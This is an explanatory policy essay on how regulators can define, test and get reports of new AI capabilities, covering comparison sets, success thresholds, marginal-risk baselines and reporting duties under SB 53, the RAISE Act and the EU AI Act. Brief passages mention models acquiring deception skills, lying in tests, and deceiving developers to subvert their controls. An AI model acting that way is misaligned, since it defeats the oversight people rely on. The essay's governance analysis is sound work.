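# New AI capabilities that no widely available system has: how regulators can identify, test and report them

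## What a new capability is and why plans to build one count as a risk factor

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a new capability is something an AI model can do that no widely available AI system can. A system is widely available if the general public can use or download it. A model that a company uses only internally, or shares with only a few chosen partners, is not widely available.

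Saying that a model "can do" something is also too vague. Suppose one model finds a serious software flaw once in fifty attempts, with an expert steering it and a large computing bill, while another finds one in half its attempts, without help, for a few dollars. Those are different capabilities, even though both models "can find serious software flaws". A usable claim therefore includes the success rate, the tools, the budget and the amount of human help. It also includes a comparison, under equal conditions, with a named and dated list of public systems, called the comparison set.

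Some AI companies set out to build models with abilities that no widely available system has, and others discover such abilities after training. Since 2023, several groups of researchers, the UK government and a nonprofit have treated new abilities, or plans to build them, as a reason for closer scrutiny, sometimes before training begins. This is a proposal about where to look, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that new abilities are dangerous.

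### How a model gains its abilities

Modern language models learn to do things like translate Farsi or debug code through training, without anyone programming in those abilities. Developers start with pre-training, in which they run a very large body of text and code through a network of adjustable numbers (the weights). They have the network repeatedly guess the next token (a word or a piece of one) and correct the weights a little after each guess. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, that this simple objective produces a broad range of abilities.

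Reinforcement learning usually comes next. Developers give the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. A developer's intentions are clearest at this stage, because someone has to choose the tasks and decide what earns points. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes reward functions in its list of what companies should tell governments about current and upcoming training runs.

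A lot can still change after that. Anderljung and colleagues tabulate five ways of getting more out of a finished model:

- further training on data from one task (fine-tuning)
- telling the model to reason step by step
- giving it tools such as a calculator or a search engine
- using models to search for better prompts
- building the model into a larger program

An AI model has been compared to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies the same idea in its definition of frontier AI, which sets no fixed threshold of computing power and instead varies with tools, permissions and operating environment. So a model that had no new capability when its training ended may have one three months later, with the same weights, because somebody wrote better software around it.

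### Abilities that developers seek and abilities that they find

Developers plan some capabilities from the start. Kolt and colleagues would ask a developer whether it intends its model for offensive cyber operations, and what methods it used to optimise for particular biological capabilities, such as predicting how a pathogen interacts with its host. A company can answer the first question before it trains anything, and could also describe the methods it plans to use, since both concern its own decisions. In an extreme case, researchers instructed a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and novel molecules predicted to be at least as toxic. Anderljung and colleagues would leave narrow systems like that to more targeted rules, partly because it is easier to hold people liable when they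 meant to build something dangerous.

The capabilities of general-purpose models are harder to predict. Shevlane and colleagues (2023) warn in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers could train models with skills in deception, cyber offence or weapons design without seeking those skills. A model's overall error on its training objective tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, but particular skills sometimes improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of modular arithmetic (which wraps round, like hours on a clock), unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

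Sceptics argue that the jumps are an artefact of strict scoring. If only an exactly correct answer counts, a model that is getting steadily closer scores zero until it starts getting answers exactly right, and its score then appears to leap. Anderljung and colleagues reply that people often care about exact success, as with a car that either crashes or doesn't, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure will predict it. For a regulator's purposes the reply seems right, because a smooth curve found afterwards gives no warning.

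Testing finds some of these abilities, but it can't show that it has found them all. *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, gives the example of lying. If a model lies in one of a hundred tests, the testers have strong evidence that it can lie, but if it lies in none, they know only that it didn't lie in those hundred situations. CFG adds that testers don't know how many abilities a model has, so users keep finding new ones after release. For instance, users discovered how much asking a model to reason step by step could improve its answers.

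A rule that depends on declared plans covers only the abilities a developer intended to build. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose model shows a leap in its ability to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company learns of this from an evaluation partway through training, and the ability could have appeared without anyone planning it.

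A new capability exists inside the company before the public can use it, whether developers set out to build it or discovered it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers often use models internally, and test them with hired workers, well before wide release. Companies may never release some models to the public, because they use them to produce intellectual property that they distribute by other means.

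*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how little outsiders can see of the way companies use their most capable models. It recommends a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable model internally. A new capability can stay out of public view for many months. For example, DeepMind announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, but Gopher's documentation suggests that DeepMind had developed it by December 2020. Gopher beat GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, on a wide range of benchmarks. For about a year, then, the set of publicly known models used for comparison was out of date, and almost nobody outside DeepMind could have known. The same issue arose again in 2026 with the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

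### Why novelty is a reason to look harder

Shevlane and colleagues call frontier models uniquely risky because more capable models create more opportunities for harm and because "novel models are less well-understood by the research community." The second reason would apply even to a model that turned out to be harmless.

Anderljung and colleagues make a similar point about exempting models that look weaker than one already known to be safe. A newer model may use a better algorithm or better data, so they conclude that simply being different may be enough to make it risky, unless the regulator can tell trivial differences from important ones. Some of them would go further and define frontier development by its aim, as work that "aims to develop novel and broad AI capabilities". Under that definition, nobody has to establish danger before deciding whether the rules apply. But an aim is hard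 to measure, and the proxy they suggest, more training compute than any deployed system, measures size. The paper also lists practices that might suit frontier models, including avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next.

Neither Kolt and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues explicitly name novelty as a risk factor. Kolt and colleagues choose their reporting categories to help recipients respond to "novel AI capabilities and risks", so they assume that novelty matters. O'Brien and colleagues would watch the developers of the most advanced models first because they expect the most powerful new capabilities there.

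The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says that the intensity of testing before release should match the risk, taking into account a model's capabilities, its novelty, where people will use it and how many people it will affect. The document states that it is not policy, and it is not law.

The Partnership on AI, in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, turns novelty into a sorting question. The nonprofit's guidance has three categories. Specialized narrow-purpose models, such as music generators, are at the bottom. Chatbots, code generators and scientific models make up the middle category, "advanced narrow and general purpose". At the top are "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models, and a yes to any one of four questions is enough to put a model there:

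- Does it enable "significantly more advanced capabilities compared to current state-of-the-art"?
- Do its parameters or computing resources greatly exceed current standards?
- Does it show evidence of self-learning beyond current AI?
- Does its provider let it execute commands or act directly in the real world?

A developer in doubt should choose the higher category. The capability question is the right kind of question, but "significantly" has no defined measure. "State of the art" also differs from public availability, because a model could far exceed everything the public can use and only match a rival's unreleased system. The question about actions is outdated. It would now put many ordinary software agents in the top category, although the guidance gives GPT-4 as an example of the middle one.

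None of these documents sets out the whole case for treating novelty as a risk factor. One part of the case is that a new ability has no record of complaints, near misses or misuse, as a familiar one does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists identifying events with no historical precedent as an unsolved problem, given how unrepresentative incident databases and past cases are. Kolt and colleagues similarly criticize the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports when they wrote, for covering only tangible harms from deployed systems. An ability that exists inside one company and has not yet hurt anyone can't show up there.

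Tests are missing too, because somebody has to imagine an ability before writing a test for it. In 2023 the UK government acknowledged that many relevant properties of models had no accepted evaluation method. According to The Decoder, in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, classes a capability as risk-relevant only if it meets five criteria, including that it be measurable. Less understood areas go into separate "Research Categories", for which OpenAI still has to develop threat models and tests. A wholly new danger would probably start out there, without established protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such company documents, gave the framework with these criteria a score of zero for identifying unknown risks and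 found no procedure for seeking out new kinds of risk before deployment.

Developers tune safeguards against the misuse they know about, so dangerous abilities they haven't discovered may go unguarded. Even for known risks, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes, many controls lack sustained evidence from deployment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Re: NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), worries about physical and digital security in particular. Companies try to predict a model's abilities so that they don't train one they can't protect, but they have no principled way to do so, and a model may "overshoot" the security prepared for it. This is one of the better reasons for asking developers about new capabilities before training rather than before release, since a thief can steal an unreleased model.

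People outside the company who would have to cope with a new ability need time to prepare. Gene-synthesis firms, which make DNA to order, might have to build screening that doesn't rely only on resemblance to known pathogens. Power grid operators might have to harden their computer systems. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation, makes the general point that behaviour that appears rapidly and unpredictably can be difficult to protect against. In the hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, the company reports its model's new cyber ability to the government, and agencies work with the company to find and patch flaws across several sectors. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, attacks, and achieves very little. The hypothetical is rather neat, but it illustrates how early notice is meant to give defenders time to fix weaknesses before an attack.

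The reason with the least direct support is that a single company would have a lead. If only one company has a capability, outsiders have no second model to examine and depend heavily on what the company tells them. O'Brien and colleagues expect the most significant new capabilities to come from five to ten companies, and the UK government describes a large information gap between those who build frontier systems and those who oversee them.

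But a lead also protects people. O'Brien and colleagues say that, until countermeasures exist, preventing harm requires that malicious actors either don't know about the capability or can't access a system that has it. A closely guarded capability at one company meets the second condition. That protection may not last, since Anderljung and colleagues reported in 2023 that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. A lead is therefore a good reason to report early, while defenders can still use the time, but it gives little reason to think a model is more dangerous than it would be if ten companies had it.

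### Objections, and how far the replies go

A new capability can be harmless, which is an objection to counting plans to build one as a risk factor. A model that invents a new method of proof in number theory, for example, has done something no public system can do, and it harms nobody. Anderljung and colleagues would agree, since they argue that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without the model (its marginal risk). They also worry about "regulatory creep", in which officials add to the list of dangerous capabilities each year until it overburdens development.

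The reply is that novelty should decide only how closely someone examines a model, and the potential for harm should decide what happens next. OpenAI's criteria work roughly this way, because a new capability must also pose a severe risk to meet them. For the proof method, a few questions about the model would probably be enough. They would still be worth asking, because a general-purpose model that has become much better at long proofs may also have become better at other long, intricate tasks, and its developer won't know until someone checks.

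A more serious objection is that a familiar ability, made cheaper, can do more harm than a new one. MIRI expects AI to make cyberattacks and misinformation campaigns cheaper by automating parts of them. Running a trained model costs far less than creating it, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. Some of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry. They said that a regime that reacts only to sudden jumps risks a "frog-in-boiling-water" crisis, in which danger builds in steps too small for any one of them to trigger a response.

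If the definition of a capability includes its budget, then doing for ten dollars what used to take ten thousand is a new capability, provided that no public system can do it for ten. The criterion that The Decoder renders as "novel" also takes cost into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reproduces the wording, which is "net new". The criterion covers outcomes that could not be achieved with existing tools and without frontier AI, including outcomes that could not be achieved at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost.

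The definition doesn't cover every case. When a company releases its new model to everyone, the ability stops being new on the same day that the number of people who could misuse it rises sharply. Slow improvement across many public models also never counts as new if the comparison set is updated along with it. The objection therefore succeeds against any regime that has novelty as its only trigger. O'Brien and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, and recommend preparing to monitor small gains continuously as well as respond to large ones.

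The last worry is that regulation could hold back useful research. Anderljung and colleagues accept that any cost imposed on developers slows innovation, other things being equal. They add that badly aimed rules could burden work on safety and reliability, and that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Companies could similarly have a reason to describe their next training runs as vaguely as possible if stating a plan to build something new brings extra questions.

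Both papers offer remedies. Kolt and colleagues would protect companies from liability arising from reporting, and would show commercially sensitive training details only to governments. Anderljung and colleagues want clear exemptions for small and academic developers. They also suggest a blanket exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, an amount of computing that would have cost nearly $100 million or more in 2023. On balance, they tentatively believe that rules this narrow can support beneficial innovation.

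They acknowledge that the exemption has a drawback. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing produces more capable models every year, so a fixed computing threshold exempts increasingly capable models. The exemption is meant to protect small teams with a clever method and a modest budget, but such a team could also be the first to build a new capability.

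## Deciding whether a capability is absent from widely available systems

A regime that looks harder at new capabilities needs a way to tell which ones are new. One usable test has five steps:

1. State the task in enough detail that a stranger could run it.
2. Name the widely available systems in the comparison set, with their versions and the date.
3. Set the success rate at which a system counts as able to do the task.
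4. Fix the budget for each task and the amount of human help.
5. Run every system under those conditions and compare the results.

The first four steps come before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a developer that wants to avoid questions or attract publicity can usually find test conditions that give the answer it prefers. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

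### Choosing the task and the comparison set

A task can easily be too broad to test. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that whether a model fits that description can't be determined as certainly as the number of operations used to train it. A task can also be too narrow. Almost any model might be the first to find flaws in one particular obscure program. A good description covers a class of targets that matters to somebody, such as the twenty most common web servers, and specifies what counts as success.

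Under US chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance not on the list is new by definition. A similar list of AI models would be less useful for identifying new capabilities, because regulators need to know what the models can do. A model that has been public for a year may have an ability that nobody has tried to bring out, so the list would also need test results.

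The set of systems used for comparison can't include every model. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. In practice the set will be a shortlist of the strongest hosted models, the strongest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and any specialised tools for the task. Specialised tools are easy to overlook because they are often small. *Recommendations*, part of a 2024 report by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, mentions biological design tools with only hundreds of millions of parameters, far fewer than the "tens of billions" in the executive order's definition.

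The tester also needs a rule for public systems that can do a task but refuse to, such as a chatbot whose safeguards stop it from writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). If the system is an open-weight model, the ability fairly clearly counts as publicly available because users can remove the safeguards, and the tester should compare the new model against a version without them. For hosted models, it seems best to record two results, one with the safeguards on and one with them off. If the public system can do the task only with its safeguards off, the new model's ability isn't new to developers, but it may be new to the public.

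General benchmarks can't replace testing the task itself. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its model Opus 4 as possibly carrying a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CFG notes that an updated version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate capability benchmarks that July. This doesn't settle whether the capability that worried Anthropic was already public, because those benchmarks didn't measure what Anthropic was measuring and Anthropic hadn't disclosed its tests.

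### Six ways a capability can be new

A capability can be new because the model can do a task that no public system can, or because it can do a known task more reliably, at greater length, at lower cost or with less effort from the user. It can also be new because the model combines abilities that public systems have only separately.

The simplest case is an unreleased model that can do a task no public system can. For example, public systems might be able to exploit flaws in ordinary office software but fail every time on the controllers that run electrical substations, while the unreleased model succeeds on half of those controllers.

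Higher reliability can matter as much as a new capability, though it is less dramatic. Going from one success in fifty attempts to one in two matters most when a failed attempt has consequences, such as setting off an alarm.

A capability can also be new because the model works for longer without help. For example, public systems might take over one machine and then lose track of the task, while the new model moves through a whole company network over two days without human direction. Although each step may be familiar, no person has to plan the attack or correct mistakes, so the number of attacks no longer depends on the number of skilled attackers.

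Cost can fall while everything else stays the same. NTIA gives a mild example: Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model outperformed its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a number of benchmarks. Smaller models are generally cheaper to run. The tester will find a difference in cost only by setting a budget that is enough for the new model but too small for the best public system.

A new model may require less skill from its user than public models do. Executive Order 14110 listed "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make weapons of mass destruction among its examples of dangerous performance. Running the model alone won't detect this kind of novelty, because an expert tester supplies the missing skill without noticing. Testers have to give the new model to one group of novices and the best public model to a similar group, then compare how far they get. Researchers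 call this an uplift study.

The last kind is a new combination of existing capabilities. For example, one public system might search the scientific literature, another plan an experiment and a third operate laboratory equipment, while no public system does all three in sequence. A model that did would have a new capability. Before accepting such a claim, the tester should check whether someone could chain the public systems together. If so, the combination was already available to anyone willing to write the connecting software, and the new model adds convenience, which may still count as lower cost or less skill.

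### How the threshold changes the answer

These kinds of novelty can turn into one another, particularly reliability and cost. For example, an unreleased model might find and exploit a flaw in 55% of attempts, at $50 an attempt and without human help, while the best public system succeeds in 20%. An attacker can easily check whether an exploit works, so failed attempts cost only money and the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

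| Budget per target | Best public system | Unreleased model | Verdict if the bar is 10% | Verdict if the bar is 50% | Verdict if the bar is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (1 attempt) | 20% | 55% | Not new | New | Neither can do it |
| $150 (3 attempts) | 49% | 91% | Not new | New | New |
| $200 (4 attempts) | 59% | 96% | Not new | Not new | New |
| $500 (10 attempts) | 89% | over 99% | Not new | Not new | New |

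The two models are the same in all twelve cases, but the unreleased one counts as having a new capability in five of them. At the 50% bar, spending another $50 changes the verdict. At the 90% bar, the unreleased model goes from lacking the capability to having a new one as spending increases. The capability would stop being new at $550, when the public system reaches 91%.

The result also depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. A public system that always cracks the same fifth of targets and never the others also averages 20%, but retrying doesn't help it. It would still be at 20% with a budget of $500, so the unreleased model would count as new at the 50% bar, provided that its own rate held up. The tester can find out whether attempts are independent only by running each system several times on each target.

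The test isn't arbitrary, but the bar has to be based on how the harm would happen. If an attacker can fail without consequences, the natural measure is the expected cost of one success, which is $250 for the public system and about $91 for the unreleased model. That difference is fairly modest. If a failed attempt alerts the defender, the success rate of the first attempt matters more, and the increase from 20% for the public system to 55% for the unreleased model is large. A regulator could reasonably ask for the whole table as well as the verdict, because a capability that is new at only one budget and one bar deserves less attention than one that is new at nearly every budget and bar.

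The bar for novelty also differs from the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, define these thresholds in terms of what a model can do and which protections would then be adequate. A rival's release of a better model does not change such a threshold, but it can immediately change whether a capability counts as new. A model can therefore have a new capability and still be far below every threshold, or cross a threshold with capabilities that widely available systems already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies' frameworks also differ from one another in how they define risk tiers and how often they require tests.

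### What legal texts compare a model with

Laws on advanced AI also need a baseline, but few use the AI systems publicly available at the time. California's SB 53 (2025) covers "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition excludes risk from information in a model's output if people can already get substantially the same information "from a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, like those behind the well-known chatbots.) The exclusion therefore applies to information available in a textbook or on a website, but not to information available only from another company's chatbot.

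The enacted law kept this wording, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reproduces in a summary written just after the governor signed the bill. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* reports that the RAISE Act has the same definition. However, Gluck's chart shortens the exclusion to information available "from another source" and omits the part about foundation models. This could mislead readers, because under the shortened version a rival's chatbot would count as another source.

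The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the same exclusion. Under it, a model is compared with the information that would be available if there were no foundation models. Companies therefore can't cite each other's releases to argue that their own output is harmless. The exclusion may become harder to apply as foundation models write a larger share of the text on the web.

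But the bill has a second baseline, which has the opposite effect. Its definition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons only where the help is "assistance that is not publicly available", with no exception for foundation models. If a rival's public chatbot already gives the same help, a developer could argue that its own model falls outside this part of the definition. SB 53 avoids the problem because its test is whether the model provides "expert-level assistance", which doesn't depend on what anyone else has released. The bill blocks this argument for information but not for weapons assistance, where it matters most. Adding the words "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons clause would fix this.

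The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The duties therefore apply to every company that reaches the frontier, not only the first, which makes sense if the concern is how much harm a model could do. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it.

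Regulators can also fix the baseline at a date. An early version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024". This was meant to keep up with better algorithms. But because the standard was fixed, the law would have covered more models each year, including quite ordinary ones. US export controls on supercomputers had the same problem in the 1990s. They defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly.

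*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses another option, an "epistemic" definition, which would cover models that regulators don't yet understand and drop them as regulators became familiar with them. This is close to the reasons for caring about novelty, but it doesn't measure whether a capability is absent from widely available systems. Regulators may know almost nothing about a model that went on sale to everyone yesterday, even though all its capabilities are now widely available. The definition would also need an official process to decide when a model has become familiar.

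Some rules relax a duty when a model offers nothing new. In the September 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind says it may adjust the security around a model that lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models permits a similar argument about security when the comparison is with open models, but they find it less clear whether the Code permits it for other safety measures. The reasoning is sound for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing what anyone can download. But an error in the comparison is more serious here than in a test that triggers extra questions, because it removes a protection instead of only wasting some time.

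### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

These reverse tests are based on the idea of marginal risk, or added risk, which Williams and colleagues contrast with absolute risk, the total amount. Marginal risk differs from novelty because it compares how much harm follows from models rather than what they can do. The two often go together, but a company can add risk without a new capability by giving millions more people access to an old one.

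Marginal risk is often easier to assess than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability, but it's often possible to say whether a model makes a particular harm easier than it was. Focusing on marginal risk also keeps regulators from blaming AI for dangers that publicly available information already creates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model raises marginal risk and is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the increase should be measured in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

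The difficulty is choosing a baseline. Williams and colleagues list several in use: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for instance, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without equivalent protection, since the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. OpenAI's version set more conditions, requiring the company to confirm rigorously that the other model had that capability, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

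One company's safeguards may not protect anybody if another company offers the same capability with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues accept this intuition, but set out three conditions for it to hold in cases of misuse. Bad actors would have to know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no advantage from using both models together. The first two conditions seem questionable and the third unlikely, since models have different strengths. The argument hardly works for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people using unsafe models.

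Other industries mostly don't accept this kind of reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They do find similar reasoning in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, while work on a novel pathogen is more likely to be unacceptable. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight, whereas AI companies were judging their rivals' models largely from public information.

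The strongest reason to distrust a moving baseline is that small increases in risk can add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can look only slightly riskier than those before it, while the total risk climbs to a level nobody would have accepted in one step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises the same concern about shifting baselines and adds that companies don't use a common baseline.

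The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* shows how easily a company could exploit a rule that judges each release only by the risk it adds beyond that of existing systems. A developer whose next model would add too much risk can reach the same level through several smaller releases. The problem grows with the number of developers. In the post's example, ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, for a total of about 10%. After a year at that rate, 120 releases would have raised the risk to 1.01^120, or about 3.3 times its starting level, though none raised it by more than 1%. Real releases won't raise risk so evenly, but it can build up this way even if every company behaves well and measures correctly.

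The novelty test compares a model with a set of public systems that changes with every release. This moving set is right for deciding whether a capability is absent today, but it can't show how far public systems have advanced since someone last considered whether society could cope with them. Regulators should therefore keep a second set, frozen at a stated date, and run the same tasks on both. A model that performs about as well as this month's public systems but far better than those of 2023 isn't novel, but it is a sign that public systems have advanced considerably. The frozen set should guide decisions about total risk, especially any decision to relax a safeguard.

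### How long a capability stays new

A capability stops being novel once a widely available system has it. This can happen when the developer releases its own model, a rival releases one, or an open-weight model reaches the same level. NTIA calls the time between a leading closed model achieving a capability and open-weight models achieving it the "policymaking runway". An open release is the hardest of the three to undo, because the government may never be able to remove a capability from circulation once anyone can download it. NTIA therefore concludes that restrictions on open models work best before that point.

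Open models probably catch up with the best closed models faster than they used to. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of about 4 months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks.

Suppose that a company discovers a new cyber capability in a closed model, and an open model matches it 4 months (about 120 days) later. If the regulator immediately starts a 30-day review of whether the capability is new, 90 days remain for warning people and fixing what they can. A 90-day review leaves 30 days. If the company also takes a month to report the capability, the 90-day review ends when the open model arrives, leaving no time for warnings or fixes before then. With a 7-month lag (about 210 days),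 the same late report and 90-day review would still leave 90 days.

These lags are averages, and a particular capability may spread much sooner or later. If the lag is measured from a closed model's public release, it leaves out any months when the company was already using the model internally. A regulator that learned of the model during those months would also have had the extra time. But the company's own release can make the capability widely available long before any open model has it.

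Reviewers should date any finding that a capability is new, and after two or three months someone should rerun the comparison before relying on it. Thirty days seems about the longest a first review of a cyber capability should take, with slower questions left for later. The review should continue even if the capability becomes public in the meantime, because defenders will then have less time and more people will be able to use the capability against them.

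Releasing the weights of a model that is ahead of all others is the one decision that can immediately end the time left to prepare for its new capabilities to become widely available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes basing scrutiny on how an open release compares with the most capable closed models: the most intensive evaluation and outside audit for releases that exceed them, standard protocols for those level with them, and lighter measures for those well below. Schuett and colleagues go further and advise developers not to release the weights of models "more capable than all existing models". Either rule requires comparing the model with both closed and open models before release, and the developers of those models may not have published the results needed to do so.

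## What developers must report under current rules

A regulator can compare a model with public systems only if it knows that the model exists. Suppose that on 3 March a frontier developer (a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations) tests an unreleased model and finds that it can take over the controllers that run electrical substations, which no public system can do. The company has used the model only internally, and nobody has stolen it or been harmed. Does the company have to tell a public authority, and if so, when?

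In most places, the developer doesn't have to report the new capability, or at least not soon. Current rules mostly require a report when something has gone wrong or when a company releases a model, and neither has happened here. The table applies the main rules to this case.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Does the substation finding count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
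| California SB 53, incidents | Serious harm from a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers | No |
| California SB 53, internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Possibly |
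| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | State officials | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, notification | A model with high-impact capabilities | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company reports the model, but not necessarily the finding |
| EU Code of Practice, model report | The model's risks, test results and safeguards | By release | European AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | Yes, but only at release |
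| EU Code of Practice, serious incidents | Deaths, serious harm, security breaches or disruption of infrastructure | 2 to 15 days | European AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory; companies may submit models for testing | Up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | None | Only if the company volunteers |

### California, New York and Illinois

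California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff from the nonprofit METR, quote its main clauses. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
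- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, except in a test designed to bring out deception

The substation finding is none of these. The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. A dangerous ability on its own, without an incident, doesn't trigger either deadline.

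Large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also send OES a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. These summaries are the most likely way for California to learn about the substation finding. But the company might have a good argument for leaving it out if the main worry is that criminals will misuse the model after release or that somebody will steal it, because the clause covers only risk from the company's own use of the model.

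Even a summary that includes the finding may arrive late. A company that sent its last summary on 1 March would not have to send the next one until 1 June, 90 days after the test. If an open model matched the ability four months after the test, OES would have about a month to warn anyone. The company can also choose another reasonable schedule by telling OES in writing.

A company's own commitments could fill the gap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for not following it. If a framework commits the company to telling the government when a model crosses a capability threshold, that commitment becomes legally binding. But the company decides what to commit to, and it can later change the framework if it publishes the change.

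The legislature could build on current rules by requiring large developers to report, within a few days, any test in which a model crosses one of the thresholds in the company's own framework. It wouldn't have to write a new definition of a dangerous capability. But the requirement would give companies a reason to set their thresholds high, so someone outside the company would have to review them.

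SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote applies only to large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a model using more than 10^26 operations, fail to report an incident and face no fine under that clause.

The start of the 15 days is also unclear. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined and advises companies to define it themselves. A company could count from the day an engineer noticed something odd, or from the day a committee confirmed the incident three weeks later. When the guide appeared, OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out interim contact details.

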